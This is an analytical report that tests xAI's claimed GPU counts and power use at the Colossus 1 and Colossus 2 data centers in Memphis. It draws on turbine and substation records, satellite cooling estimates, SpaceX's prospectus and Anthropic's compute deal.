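In these counts, the 14 small units from the summer of 2024 are a Caterpillar model rated at 5.2 MW each. Patel and SELC had both put them at 2.5 MW each. The higher rating raises the units' total from 35 to 73 MW. The June count also includes two of the large turbines that Patel's estimate left out. With 8 MW from the grid, the site could have had as much as 114 MW on 22 July 2024, when Musk announced that training had started.

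That is still less than the 120 MW that 100,000 GPUs need at the low value, but the gap falls from 77 MW to 6 MW. Hot weather would have widened it, while power caps or one more large turbine could have closed it. The power supply alone is no longer strong evidence that the full cluster couldn't have been running that day. The report that, a week earlier, workers still had to put the GPUs into racks is better evidence.

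Rating the small units at 5.2 MW each strengthens the case for autumn 2024. The 18 turbines in SELC's August letter then come to 139 MW, and the grid's 50 MW brings the total to 189 MW, or almost 1.9 kW for each of 100,000 GPUs.

The November 2024 turbine count also makes it more plausible that xAI had doubled the cluster by early December. The 413 MW capacity given with that count is probably wrong, because SELC counted seven more turbines in February, including five large ones, yet the total stated capacity hardly rose. At the ratings implied by the July 2025 figures, the November turbines could produce about 260 MW. With 50 MW from the grid, the total would be 310 MW, enough for 155,000 to 258,000 GPUs. xAI could therefore have powered 200,000 GPUs in December if most of the turbines were working and each GPU needed no more than about 1.55 kW. All of these turbine counts come from SELC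 and its allies. The House letter relies on the same counts, so it doesn't independently confirm them.

### Three substations

The site has three substations, which sources number differently. Their positions in the Federation of American Scientists' report make them easier to tell apart.

| Position | Power to the site | Other names for it |
|---|---|---|
| Northeast | 8 MW | The existing substation |
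| Northwest | 142 MW, since May 2025 | MLGW's first new substation; Epoch AI's second |
| Southeast | 150 MW planned | MLGW's second new substation; Epoch AI's third; Cleanview's second |

In its 5 May 2025 update, MLGW confirmed that it was delivering the first 150 MW of a total of 300 MW and said that xAI was paying for the southeast substation to receive the rest. MLGW expected to supply the additional power in the fall, or by December at the latest. This depended on completing the substation, upgrading transmission lines and getting TVA board approval.

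The schedule slipped. In Epoch AI's satellite image from 17 September, the southeast substation looked complete but did not appear to be connected to the building. Construction was still visible in its yard on 19 October. The next image Epoch AI describes, from 11 February 2026, shows cables connecting the substation to the building.

TVA's board met the same day, with a quorum for the first time in nearly a year, according to WKMS's *After Trump's shakeup, TVA board votes to keep coal burning* (2026). WHVO's *TVA board votes to extend operations at two major coal plants* reported that the board authorized up to 150 additional megawatts of firm power for xAI through MLGW. WKMS wrote that the data center would "begin by drawing 150 megawatts a month", but "a month" is a mistake because megawatts already measure a rate, and the site had been receiving 150 MW since the previous May. Grist correctly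 described the vote as letting xAI double its power.

The grid supply was therefore most likely 150 MW until February 2026 and up to 300 MW afterwards. An interim arrangement could have provided the extra power earlier, but only after xAI had connected the substation. Neither the vote nor the cables show how much power the site drew once both were in place.

### The supply for 230,000 GPUs

In July 2025, Musk claimed 230,000 GPUs, including 30,000 GB200s. These would need an estimated 290 to 490 MW. Epoch AI puts their IT power at 340 MW, so even a full 300 MW from the grid would fall 40 MW short before counting the power needed for cooling.

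Cooling and losses raise the 340 MW of IT load to 388 MW at a PUE of 1.14 and 476 MW at 1.4. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts the typical ratio of facility power to IT power at 1.3, which gives a total of 442 MW. With 300 MW from the grid, turbines would have to supply 88 to 176 MW, which would take six to 11 of the 12 installed turbines at full output.

The site would not need turbines if its servers drew less than their maximum power. Epoch AI's 340 MW estimate is based on rated server power, but servers in the 64-server training run averaged about three quarters of their rating. At that level, the fleet's IT power would be about 258 MW, and an efficient cooling system would bring the total to roughly 295 MW. This is just within 300 MW and leaves almost no margin for peaks.

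In the table, the last column assumes that the GPUs running include the same proportion of GB200s as the whole fleet.

| Period and assumption | Grid | Turbines | Total | GPUs that could run at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025, all turbines counted on 1 July | 150 MW | 387 MW | 537 MW | all 230,000 |
| July 2025, only the 11 SMT-130s | 150 MW | 182 MW | 332 MW | 156,000 to 230,000 |
| September 2025 to February 2026, grid alone | 150 MW | none | 150 MW | 70,000 to 119,000 |
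| The same months, 12 turbines | 150 MW | 198 MW | 348 MW | 163,000 to 230,000 |
| The same, one turbine in reserve and the rest losing 10% to heat | 150 MW | 163 MW | 313 MW | 147,000 to 230,000 |
| After the February 2026 vote, grid alone | 300 MW | none | 300 MW | 141,000 to 230,000 |
| After the vote, 12 turbines | 300 MW | 198 MW | 498 MW | all 230,000 |

When Musk made the claim in July, xAI had more than enough equipment, assuming most of the turbines in the 1 July image were still there three weeks later. The margin was much smaller from September to February, when all 230,000 GPUs could have run only if they needed no more than 348 MW, which is in the lower half of the estimated range.

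Running the whole fleet in those months would also have required turbines around the clock. Even if the fleet drew only 290 MW, the turbines would have had to supply 140 MW beyond what the grid delivered, which is the full output of about nine of the 12. If the turbines were only for emergencies, as the Chamber said, many of the GPUs were idle until the second 150 MW arrived.

Cleanview also counted 119 Megapacks in its images and estimated they could deliver about 120 MW, but batteries could not cover a shortfall that lasted for months.

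### Estimating power from cooling equipment

Servers turn their power into heat, so a data center's cooling equipment indicates how much power its designers expected the computers to use. Epoch AI estimates that power from satellite images in three steps.

Analysts first identify the type of cooling unit and count how many there are. An air-cooled chiller is a rectangular box with many small fans on top, while a cooling tower has a few fans, each several meters wide. Telling them apart requires an image in which each pixel covers 30 centimeters or less.

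To estimate how much heat each unit can remove, Epoch AI compared the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found that capacity depends closely on the number of fans, their diameter and the unit's floor space. At a Google data center in Omaha, it counted seven towers with two 5.5-meter fans each and estimated a total capacity of 210.5 MW. The water flow listed in a permit for the same equipment converts to about 212 MW.

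The last step converts heat into electricity:

IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The cooling overhead is needed because lights and power supplies also produce heat.

Epoch AI warns that a cooling unit's real capacity can be anywhere from half to twice the estimate, depending on how the operator runs it. Its results have been between 77% and 118% of the reference values, although it adjusted the model using some of the same data. Mistaking one kind of unit for another causes much larger errors. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for the building.

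The method also measures only how much heat the equipment could remove. A site may have cooling for GPUs that haven't arrived, or may run only half its chips with every cooling unit in place.

The power estimates for Colossus 1 are too uncertain to test the GPU count closely. They run from about 200 to 500 MW, according to a Federation of American Scientists author who had worked on the images for Epoch AI. Epoch AI considers an estimate based on a known number of chips more trustworthy. Its 340 MW figure appears to be based on a chip count, like its earlier figures for the site, so it can't confirm Musk's count.

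### The dip in autumn 2025

Epoch AI's timeline for the site falls sharply in September and recovers in November.

| Date | Computing capacity | IT power |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July 2025 | 276,000 H100-equivalents | 340 MW |
| 17 September 2025 | 209,000 H100-equivalents | 268 MW |
| 19 October 2025 | 209,000 H100-equivalents | 268 MW |
| 7 November 2025 | 276,000 H100-equivalents | 340 MW |

In September, Epoch AI saw that xAI had removed some air-cooled chillers and was adding large cooling towers, and that the southeast substation wasn't connected. The October image still showed construction around the towers. By February 2026, xAI had disconnected or removed all the chillers. None of these observations shows whether the GPUs were running, so they don't confirm the impression the timeline could give, that xAI switched off about a quarter of its computing capacity for seven weeks.

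Changing the cooling equipment could have caused a real shutdown. If xAI removed chillers before the towers were ready, it would have had to turn off some of the servers those chillers cooled. But it could also have kept the chillers running until the towers worked, and both were on the site in October.

The lower figure may come from the power supply rather than the cooling equipment. The grid's 150 MW and the 198 MW from 12 turbines add up to 348 MW, and dividing by Epoch AI's typical ratio of 1.3 gives 268 MW of IT power, which matches the lower figure. The match could be a coincidence, but a limit on power supply would explain why the dip begins after xAI removed its temporary turbines and ends when Epoch AI expected the new substation to be working. If so, the lower figure is the most IT power that Epoch AI thought the site could support, calculated from the same supply as in the ledger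 above.

The recovery has even less support. In its 7 November entry, Epoch AI notes only that the substation "was expected to power the building in Fall". TVA's board did not approve the power until February, so if the unconnected substation held the site back, the dip should have lasted about three months longer. There may also have been no dip. At the low value, the whole fleet needed 290 MW, well within the 348 MW available. Cooling towers also generally use less electricity than air-cooled chillers. For 340 MW of IT power, lowering the PUE by 0.1 would save 34 MW.

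The dip is therefore an inference from a model, not an observed shutdown. It is also too small for the cooling method to detect reliably. The full 340 MW is 1.27 times the reduced figure, and Epoch AI expects its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value only 80% of the time.

Thermal images from those weeks could help settle the question. At the low value, the full fleet would have needed about nine turbines at full output on top of grid power, and Epoch AI's reduced fleet about five. Only five hot turbines would therefore suggest a real reduction, but nine could mean either that the full fleet was running or that the turbines were sharing a smaller load. Images of the remaining chillers and the new towers would show which of them were removing heat.

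Meter readings would be more conclusive. Shutting down that much equipment would have cut the site's load by roughly 60 to 100 MW for weeks, and the drop would appear in the combined records of grid power and gas use. Neither record would be enough alone, since xAI could have moved the load from one supply to the other. The turbine records that the permit requires cover these months. In July 2026, the House Democrats also asked Musk for the dates when every turbine at the site had been online.

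## What SpaceX and Anthropic disclosed about Colossus 1 in 2026

In May 2026, SpaceX and Anthropic, which both had inside knowledge of Colossus 1, published figures that outsiders could compare with their own estimates. SpaceX described the original cluster in the prospectus for its upcoming public share sale. Anthropic, which had just agreed to rent the site, gave totals for all of it.

SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the version of the prospectus filed on 1 June, describes a first cluster of "approximately 100,000 H100 processors, approximately 130 megawatts of compute power". SpaceX wrote that it brought this cluster online in 122 days.

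Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* put all of Colossus 1 at "more than 300 megawatts of new capacity (over 220,000 NVIDIA GPUs)", available within the month. Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026) reported the statement on 6 May. *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026), released the same day by SpaceXAI, the AI business that SpaceX formed out of xAI, also gave "over 220,000" GPUs. It listed H100s, H200s and GB200s but gave no power figure.

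### What the megawatts measure

Neither company said whether its megawatts were IT power or facility power. SpaceX wrote in the prospectus that its two Memphis sites together provide about 1 gigawatt of compute power, "with additional power capacity available for data center operations". Compute power therefore seems to exclude cooling.

Dividing 130 MW by 100,000 GPUs gives 1,300 watts per GPU, which falls between Nvidia's maximum rating for a whole server (1,275 watts per GPU) and the rating with its share of storage and network equipment included (1,389 watts). Cooling and losses would bring the site's total to between 148 and 182 MW. At a PUE of 1.15, the total would be about 150 MW, the amount TVA agreed to supply in November 2024. This supports the reading that "Phase I" in the Greater Memphis Chamber's announcement meant the first 100,000 GPUs.

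SpaceX's 130 MW figure is probably a rating rather than a measurement. At the average draw of the 64-server training run, 100,000 H100s with their storage and network would use about 105 MW. SpaceX's figure is about a quarter higher, and close to the number of GPUs multiplied by Nvidia's maximum power rating.

It is less clear whether Anthropic's figure of "more than 300" MW is IT power or facility power. Epoch AI presumes that it is IT power, and SpaceX's numbers support this. The prospectus implies about 1.9 kW for each GB200 at Colossus 2. If Colossus 1 has 30,000 GB200s at that rate and 190,000 older chips at 1.30 kW each, they draw 304 MW in total, which closely matches Anthropic's figure. But 300 MW is also the most the grid could deliver to the site after TVA's vote in February 2026, so the figure may come from the power contract. It would then be facility power, leaving only 214 to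 263 MW for the computers.

If the computers alone need 300 MW at full load, the whole site needs 342 to 420 MW, and three to eight of its 12 turbines have to run in addition to a full grid supply. If 300 MW covers the whole site, the grid is enough and the turbines can be backup, as the Chamber said they were. The first reading is more likely because it matches SpaceX's per-chip figures, but the match isn't proof.

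SpaceX used such terms loosely in its later results. In August 2026, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that SpaceX's compute capacity had been 0.4 gigawatts a year earlier. Most of that should have been at Colossus 1, because Colossus 2 did not yet have a working cluster in mid-2025, going by the satellite images that Epoch AI matched to the prospectus. But the 200,000 GPUs that xAI claimed at the time come to only 0.26 gigawatts at SpaceX's figure of 1.30 kW each. Either the 0.4 gigawatts included cooling, or it included computers somewhere else.

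### The outside estimates against the disclosures

The percentages show how far each estimate lies above the figure that SpaceX or Anthropic disclosed.

| Estimate | Disclosed figure | Difference | Do definitions explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel: 155 MW for 100,000 H100s | About 130 MW | 19% | Only if he included cooling, which his own article indicates he did not |
| Epoch AI: 139 MW for the same cluster | About 130 MW | 7% | Possibly, if SpaceX left out storage and network equipment |
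| Epoch AI: 340 MW for the whole site | More than 300 MW | At most 13% | No, if both are IT power; if Anthropic meant facility power, the gap is wider |
| Musk: 230,000 GPUs | Over 220,000 | At most 5% | Definitions of power don't apply to a count of chips |

SpaceX's figure of "approximately" 130 MW is imprecise enough to affect the smaller gaps. If it was rounded from a number between 125 and 135 MW, Epoch AI's estimate was 3 to 11% too high and Patel's was 15 to 24% too high.

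Patel's 155 MW estimate covers only servers and networking, so most of its difference from SpaceX's figure is probably the planning margin he included. As an estimate of facility power, it would be almost exactly right, since 130 MW at a PUE of 1.19 is 155 MW.

Epoch AI's 340 MW estimate uses Musk's count of 230,000 GPUs, not Anthropic's 220,000. At SpaceX's power per chip, 230,000 GPUs would need about 317 MW, so Epoch AI's estimate is 7% higher. Its estimate for the first cluster was also 7% above SpaceX's, so Epoch AI seems to overestimate power per GPU slightly but consistently. If Anthropic's 300 MW is facility power, though, Epoch AI overestimated the site's IT power by 29 to 59%.

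The gap between 230,000 and "over 220,000" may just be rounding, though some chips may have failed or SpaceX may have moved some elsewhere. The lower number suggests that the 30,000 GB200s in Musk's July 2025 claim were single GPUs rather than modules of two. If they were modules, the site would have had about 260,000 GPUs, and "over 220,000" would be an odd way to describe that total.

### What 122 days means for the July claim

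The build time SpaceX disclosed makes it very unlikely that all 100,000 GPUs were online on 22 July 2024. The prospectus passage gives no start date, but three other sources suggest one. Epoch AI's satellite timeline dates the start of construction to 24 April 2024, when a new road appeared on the site. Musk's 2 September announcement implies a start date of 3 May. xAI's timeline puts the February 2025 expansion 276 days after groundbreaking, which implies groundbreaking in May 2024.

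| Start of construction | Day 122 | Days still to go on 22 July |
|---|---|---|
| 24 April (satellite images) | 24 August | 33 |
| 3 May (counting back from Musk's announcement) | 2 September | 42 |
| 1 to 28 May (counting back from February 2025) | 31 August to 27 September | 40 to 67 |

If the build took 122 days and finished by 22 July, xAI would have started by 22 March, a month before the first work that Epoch AI saw. SpaceX presents the 122 days as an achievement, comparing them with an industry norm of about two years for a 100 MW data center on an empty site, so it had no reason to overstate the build time.

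Lockwood records Nvidia's figure of 19 days from the first rack to the start of training, which supports the same conclusion. If training began on 22 July, the first rack arrived around 3 July. The full cluster needed about 1,560 racks of 64 GPUs. Installing them all in 19 days would have required 82 racks a day, compared with about 26 a day if the work continued until 2 September.

The build time is useful evidence because it doesn't depend on the generators' ratings, and the later, higher ratings for the small generators weakened the power argument for July. Musk's literal statement that training had started is still compatible with a cluster about two thirds built.

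The disclosure for September fits the power supply. At the same higher ratings, the grid and the 18 turbines could provide 189 MW on paper, and SpaceX's figure implies a need for 148 to 182 MW. But SpaceX again used "online" without defining it, so we can't tell from the prospectus whether all 100,000 GPUs were computing on 2 September or not until about three weeks later, as Semafor's sources said.

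### How far to trust a prospectus

A prospectus deserves more weight than a post on X because American securities law makes a company liable to investors for material untrue statements in it, meaning those that would matter to a reasonable investor. SpaceX's lawyers therefore had a reason to check the numbers. SpaceX told investors that it had reused the shell of an existing factory, whereas SpaceXAI wrote in a less careful press release that Colossus was "built from the ground up".

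The liability has limits. SpaceX had revenue of $18.7 billion in 2025, so an investor would struggle to show that an error of 10 or 20 MW in describing a two-year-old cluster was material. The Securities and Exchange Commission does not vouch for a prospectus's accuracy. SpaceX also planned bylaws that would bar class actions and send shareholders' securities claims to a Texas business court, or to arbitration if another court refused to transfer the case. It warned that suing over a small claim could cost more than the shareholder recovered.

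The filing was also a draft that SpaceX could still change. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* analyzed a cost disclosure that SpaceX had removed from it.

### What a customer can count

Anthropic can check the number of GPUs better than any outsider, because it can send work to each one and see which respond. It also has a strong reason to check, because it pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, after a reduced fee in May and June 2026 while the capacity grew. Either company can end the agreements with 90 days' notice. These terms are from SpaceX's original May filing, as copied by Willison (2026), a software developer.

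But the figure was published before any such count. On 6 May, Anthropic described capacity it expected to receive within the month, and Epoch AI assumes that Anthropic began using the site around 1 June. Anthropic and SpaceXAI both wrote "over 220,000" on the same day, so the number almost certainly came from SpaceX or from the contract, and the two statements should count as one source.

SpaceX's later cloud revenue is weak evidence that the capacity was real. SiliconANGLE reported that cloud agreements signed in the second quarter of 2026 had already brought SpaceX $1.6 billion, so customers were paying for a large amount of computing. However, Anthropic's contract covers both Memphis sites, and nobody outside the two companies can tell how much of the money was for Colossus 1.

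Both companies also stood to gain from reporting a large number of GPUs. The Decoder's *How Anthropic's 80x growth blew past its own infrastructure* pointed out that SpaceX wanted a paying business customer just before its share sale. Anthropic needed to reassure customers who had been complaining about usage limits. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said revenue and usage had grown at an annualized rate of 80 times in the first quarter, while the company had planned for 10 times. Both companies still gave a lower GPU figure than Musk's, which makes their figure slightly more credible.

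Neither SpaceX nor Anthropic published meter readings, so their disclosures don't show how much electricity the site consumed. "Access to" 300 MW describes what a customer may use, and 130 MW appears to describe what the equipment could draw.

### Why agreement with Epoch AI proves less than it seems to

Epoch AI's estimates agree with the companies' disclosures to within about 13%, or 7% for the first cluster. The two are not fully independent, because the sources Epoch AI lists for Colossus 1 include Musk's breakdown of the GPUs and Anthropic's announcement, alongside the utility's disclosure, the turbine permit and the Southern Environmental Law Center's appeal.

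For the first cluster, Epoch AI used xAI's 2024 figure of 100,000 GPUs, and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, gave the same number in 2026. The agreement between their power figures therefore tests only the power per GPU (1.39 kW for Epoch AI and 1.30 kW for SpaceX). Even this test is partly circular if SpaceX also started from Nvidia's ratings. If xAI had installed only 80,000 GPUs and kept claiming 100,000, Epoch AI's estimate would have matched the prospectus just as well.

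The comparison shows that outsiders can convert a GPU count into megawatts fairly accurately. This makes the earlier power checks more credible, because they depended on the same conversion, but it doesn't help confirm the count itself.

A check on xAI's GPU counts is circular unless it starts from something xAI didn't report. The turbines in aerial photographs and MLGW's 300 MW both meet that condition, and together they show that by 2026 the site had enough power for the number of GPUs claimed. Estimates based on cooling equipment would also meet it, but at Colossus 1 they are too uncertain to help. In Epoch AI's *satellite explorer*, cooling and turbine calculations check the prospectus's figures for Colossus 2 more closely.

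### The report of 11% utilization

In 2026, The Information reported that xAI's model FLOPs utilization (MFU) had been around 11% in recent weeks. Its source had seen the figure in an internal memo, which Business Insider had reported first. FLOPs are floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic of AI training. MFU compares the useful arithmetic a company gets out of its chips with the most they could theoretically do:

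MFU = operations per second that the model requires ÷ (number of GPUs × peak operations per second of each GPU)

Training a standard language model takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token, or piece of text, it processes. An H100 can theoretically perform about 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. If 100,000 of them trained a model with a trillion parameters, they would process about 6.6 million tokens a second at an MFU of 40% and about 1.8 million at 11%. Every GPU could be switched on and assigned to the job in both cases.

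Some performance is lost while GPUs wait for data from their own memory or results from thousands of other GPUs. Other losses come from work that the formula doesn't count, such as repeating calculations to save memory. The Information explained that training also comes in bursts, because activity falls while researchers study the results and decide what to do next. The score also depends on the choice of peak. H100s are twice as fast at 8-bit precision, so the same run scores half as much against the 8-bit peak.

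Wccftech's *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs* concluded that xAI was getting the equivalent of about 60,000 GPUs out of its fleet. That is correct as a measure of output relative to the theoretical maximum, but not as a count of GPUs in use. The same headline gave Meta and Google 43 to 46%, which doesn't mean that they leave more than half of their GPUs switched off. A researcher at a rival company told The Information that most of xAI's competitors found it difficult to exceed 40%, but also called 11% "appallingly low".

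Electricity use doesn't fall in proportion to useful work either. The Brookhaven server still drew 46% of its rated power under its lightest training load. An MFU of 11% therefore doesn't mean that 89% of the GPUs lacked power.

The memo's 11% figure also does not show that all the GPUs were running. If xAI averaged over every GPU it owned, the figure could be 11% with just over a quarter of them working at 40% and the rest idle. If it averaged only over GPUs assigned to training jobs, the figure would exclude the idle ones. The figure also covered a fleet of about 500,000 GPUs, more than twice as many as Colossus 1 had, and does not show how many were running there in 2024 or 2025.

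Other reports from 2026 suggest that Colossus 1's problems were in its network and its mix of chips, not its power supply. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, summarized a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had run into communication delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect the site to its other data centers. *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*, in Tom's Hardware, attributed the problems to the mix of GPU types within the site. In synchronized training, faster chips have to wait for slower ones, so adding 30,000 GB200s to 200,000 older chips could lower the efficiency of a job that used them all. The headline's claim that the site "couldn't be used to train Grok" is too strong, since xAI had trained Grok 3 there.

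Mixed chips are much less of a problem for Anthropic, which said it would use the site to increase capacity for its Claude subscribers. Small groups of GPUs can answer subscribers' queries separately. Anthropic could therefore use all 220,000 GPUs at once without testing Musk's May 2025 claim that more than 200,000 were "training coherently".

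## Colossus 2 in 2026: a second test of the same checks

In January 2026, Musk announced on X that Colossus 2, xAI's second Memphis data center, was the industry's first gigawatt training cluster and would reach 1.5 gigawatts (GW) by April. Komersant's *Musk's company is the first in the world* reported the post on 18 January. A day later, Epoch AI replied that the site was running but probably wouldn't reach 1 GW until May, because it lacked the cooling. This check contradicted xAI's claim within days, whereas at Colossus 1 the best outside evidence had usually appeared weeks or months after a claim and had often ended up supporting xAI.

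Colossus 2 is in Whitehaven, a district of Memphis. According to Cleanview, xAI generates the data center's electricity at a former Duke Energy plant in Southaven, Mississippi, and sends it across the state line. The first chips there were Nvidia GB200s, and later ones are GB300s, a newer model that draws slightly more power.

### A gigawatt claim and 350 MW of cooling

Press reports linked Musk's one-gigawatt figure to 550,000 GPUs but disagreed about whether that many were already running. Hardwareluxx's *Colossus 2 Supercomputer* reported that about 550,000 were in use. Kyrgyz news agency 24.KG's *Компания Маска первая в мире преодолела порог в 1 гигаватт вычислений* described up to 550,000 as planned.

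Epoch AI estimated Colossus 2's cooling capacity at about 350 MW from the cooling units visible in satellite images. It concluded that this was too little for 550,000 Blackwell GPUs at full power, "even in winter conditions", according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. xAI does not appear to have published a reply.

At 1.6 to 2.9 kW per GPU, the range used earlier for GB200s, a site with 550,000 GPUs needs 880 to 1,600 MW. Its cooling would have to remove 770 to 1,140 MW of heat, roughly equal to the GPUs' IT power. A cooling capacity of 350 MW could serve 170,000 to 250,000 of them. Epoch AI warns that a cooling unit's real capacity can be twice what Epoch estimates, but even 700 MW would have been too little for all 550,000.

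Cold air increases cooling capacity, but less for chillers than for dry coolers. A dry cooler, essentially a large radiator with fans, sheds heat in proportion to the temperature difference between its coolant and the outside air, so it removes much more in January than in August. A chiller's compressor limits how much heat it can move. The units working in January were probably chillers, because Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, a timeline of the site, lists the first array of dry coolers as almost complete on 13 January and in operation by 6 April. If the 350 MW included that array, the working capacity was lower still.

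Hidden cooling is a weaker objection, because the heat has to leave the building somewhere. In September 2025, Epoch AI counted 121 chillers that could support 200 MW, or about 1.65 MW each. Even at the lowest estimate of the load, xAI would have needed about 250 more chillers to close the gap, either missing from the January satellite image or added in the few days after it.

The electricity supply was also too small. The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* summarizes a court opinion on the turbines in Southaven. The plaintiffs allege that xAI installed them between August and 18 December 2025, and that at least 27 turbines, totaling at least 495 MW, were there in April 2026. That capacity could power 171,000 to 309,000 GPUs. In January 2026, 24.KG reported only seven turbines of 35 MW each, or 245 MW. Komersant wrote that the Memphis grid could not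 provide the capacity the project needed.

Different parties counted the cooling equipment and the turbines, and both counts put the limit at roughly 170,000 to 300,000 GPUs that could run at once. Neither count rules out that xAI had more chips in the building, switched off.

In 2025, Epoch AI projected that Colossus 2's facility power would pass 1 GW in February 2026, only weeks after Musk's announcement, so it had not been pessimistic about the site. It later moved the date to May because of newer images.

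### What SpaceX told investors

The prospectus that SpaceX filed on 1 June supports Epoch AI's account. It describes two clusters online at Colossus 2 and a third phase still to come.

| Part of Colossus 2 | GPUs | Compute power | Time to bring online |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cluster | About 110,000 GB200s | About 210 MW | 91 days |
| Second cluster | 110,000 GB300s | 220 MW | 64 days |
| Next phase, expected | At least 220,000 GB300s | Over 400 MW | Not stated |

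SpaceX gives no calendar dates, but the site cannot have had more online in January than the 220,000 GPUs and 430 MW it had by June. Cooling and losses would raise the 430 MW to 490–600 MW. By the company's own figures, the January claim is therefore false as a statement about power in use at Colossus 2.

SpaceX still calls xAI the first company to deploy a "gigawatt-scale" training cluster. Its glossary defines that term as infrastructure "designed to generate, transmit, or consume" about a gigawatt or more, so a half-built site can qualify if its design is large enough.

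The filing also gives the two Memphis sites a combined "approximately 1.0 gigawatt of compute power", but the parts don't add up to that. At SpaceX's power per chip, the 230,000 GPUs that Musk lists at Colossus 1 come to about 317 MW. Adding the two clusters at Colossus 2 brings the total to 747 MW, about 253 MW short. Using Epoch AI's 340 MW for Colossus 1 still leaves a gap of 230 MW. Including the whole next phase raises the total to more than 1,140 MW, which is too high.

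The definition of "Nameplate Compute Draw" later in the filing probably explains the difference. SpaceX calculates this figure by multiplying the number of GPUs installed at the end of a quarter by the "all-in power draw" of each. It reached 1.0 GW on 31 March 2026. It includes installed chips whether or not they are running, and SpaceX states that it does not represent actual consumption. A gap of 253 MW would be about 127,000 GB300s, a little over half of the next phase, installed but not yet online.

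The definition explicitly excludes cooling and distribution losses, so cooling can't explain the gap, even though the arithmetic would fit equally well (747 MW × 1.34 = 1.0 GW). For the same reason, cooling can't explain the surprisingly high 0.4 GW that SpaceX reported for mid-2025.

Later results show a similar gap. Fortune's *SpaceX revenue surges 92% to $7.8 billion* (2026) gives the mid-2026 total, and Gulf News' *SpaceX revenue soars 161% in Q3* gives the totals for September 2025 and 2026. Heffernan writes in *SpaceX*, an investment commentary, that the mid-2026 figure is also Nameplate Compute Draw. The third column multiplies SpaceX's power per chip by the number of GPUs that SpaceX, Musk or Epoch AI counted as online.

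| Date | SpaceX's total | GPUs online at both sites | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2025 | 0.4 GW | 0.26 GW | 0.14 GW |
| 30 September 2025 | 0.6 GW | 0.32 GW | 0.28 GW |
| 31 March 2026 | 1.0 GW | 0.75 GW | 0.25 GW |
| 30 June 2026 | 1.4 GW | 1.19 GW | 0.21 GW |
| 30 September 2026 | 1.7 GW | 1.41 GW | 0.29 GW |

Rounding accounts for up to 0.05 GW in each row. The rest is roughly consistent with SpaceX always having at least one batch of 110,000 chips (about 0.2 GW) installed and waiting. GPUs at any other data centers it owns would count as well, and SpaceX has not published a breakdown separating the two.

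### Epoch AI's estimate after January

Epoch AI's estimate of IT power at Colossus 2 roughly quadrupled between January and June 2026. The timeline gives the basis for each step.

| Date of image | Epoch AI's IT power | SpaceX's compute power | Separate evidence from equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 October 2025 and 13 January 2026 | 239 MW | 210 MW | Chillers for 200 MW in September |
| 6 April 2026 | 490 MW | 430 MW | Cooling "consistent", no figure given |
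| 15 June 2026 | 946 MW | About 830 MW | Cooling for about 850 MW, turbines for about 900 MW |
| 25 February 2027, projected | 1,531 MW | None | Cooling for about 1,390 MW, plus possible mobile units |

In each of the first three rows, the estimate equals SpaceX's figure multiplied by 1.14, Epoch AI's usual allowance for storage, networking and other equipment. Epoch AI therefore took the exact numbers from the prospectus and applied them retroactively to earlier images. The cooling and turbines serve as a check on those numbers.

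The equipment matches the estimate fairly well. In June, it could support 850 to 900 MW, 5 to 10% below the estimate. The gap may exist because Epoch AI read "compute power" as the draw of the GPU servers alone. If SpaceX's figure already included storage and networking, the IT power would be about 830 MW, which both the cooling and the turbines could support.

The June step needs the most caution. In its filing two weeks earlier, SpaceX had said only what it expected the next phase to bring online "once fully operational". Epoch AI treated the phase as finished because the site had the cooling and generating capacity for it, but that equipment shows only that the site could support the chips.

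On September 25, Musk listed 110,000 GB200s and 440,000 GB300s at Colossus 2. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* described them as already operating. His count thus reached 550,000, the number press reports had linked to 1 GW in January. At SpaceX's power per chip, these GPUs would draw 1.09 GW.

The site probably crossed a gigawatt of facility power before that. With Epoch AI's typical ratio of 1.3 for cooling and losses, facility power was about 640 MW in early April and 1,230 MW in mid-June, so Epoch AI's forecast of a gigawatt in May looks about right. Musk's forecast of 1.5 GW by April was much too early. Epoch AI expects the site to reach 1.5 GW of IT power in February 2027.

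### Counting the turbines in Southaven

The published turbine counts for Southaven range from seven to 69, because they cover different machines on different dates.

| Number | What it counts | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Turbines of 35 MW each that 24.KG reported as powering the site | January 2026 |
| 27 | Turbines that campaigners said were running without permits | Notice of intent to sue, February 2026 |
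| 41 | Permanent turbines that Mississippi allowed xAI to install | Permit, March 2026 |
| At least 27 | Gas turbines on the site, according to the NAACP's lawsuit | As of 7 April 2026 |
| 69 | Temporary turbines that SpaceXAI agreed to remove | Agreement, July 2026 |

The 41 turbines in the permit were for a future power plant. HNGN's *Elon Musk's AI Company xAI to Build Power Plant in Southaven* (2026) reported that the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality approved the plant in March, while xAI was running "more than a dozen" temporary turbines there. Skidmore, who covered the site for Data Center Dynamics, put the permanent plant at 1.2 GW, or 29 MW per turbine. The 27 turbines in the lawsuit average 18 MW. Adding the permitted turbines to the temporary ones would therefore count planned turbines as existing ones, and multiplying either count by the other group's average size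 would give the wrong capacity.

Plaintiffs who opposed the plant alleged the figure of 27, and they gave it as a minimum ("at least"). The figure of 69 has better support, since the operator and the regulator agreed on it. Nguyen (2026), in *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*, reported that the agreement covered all the temporary turbines there. That doesn't establish that all 69 had been running at once, because some could have been spares or in storage.

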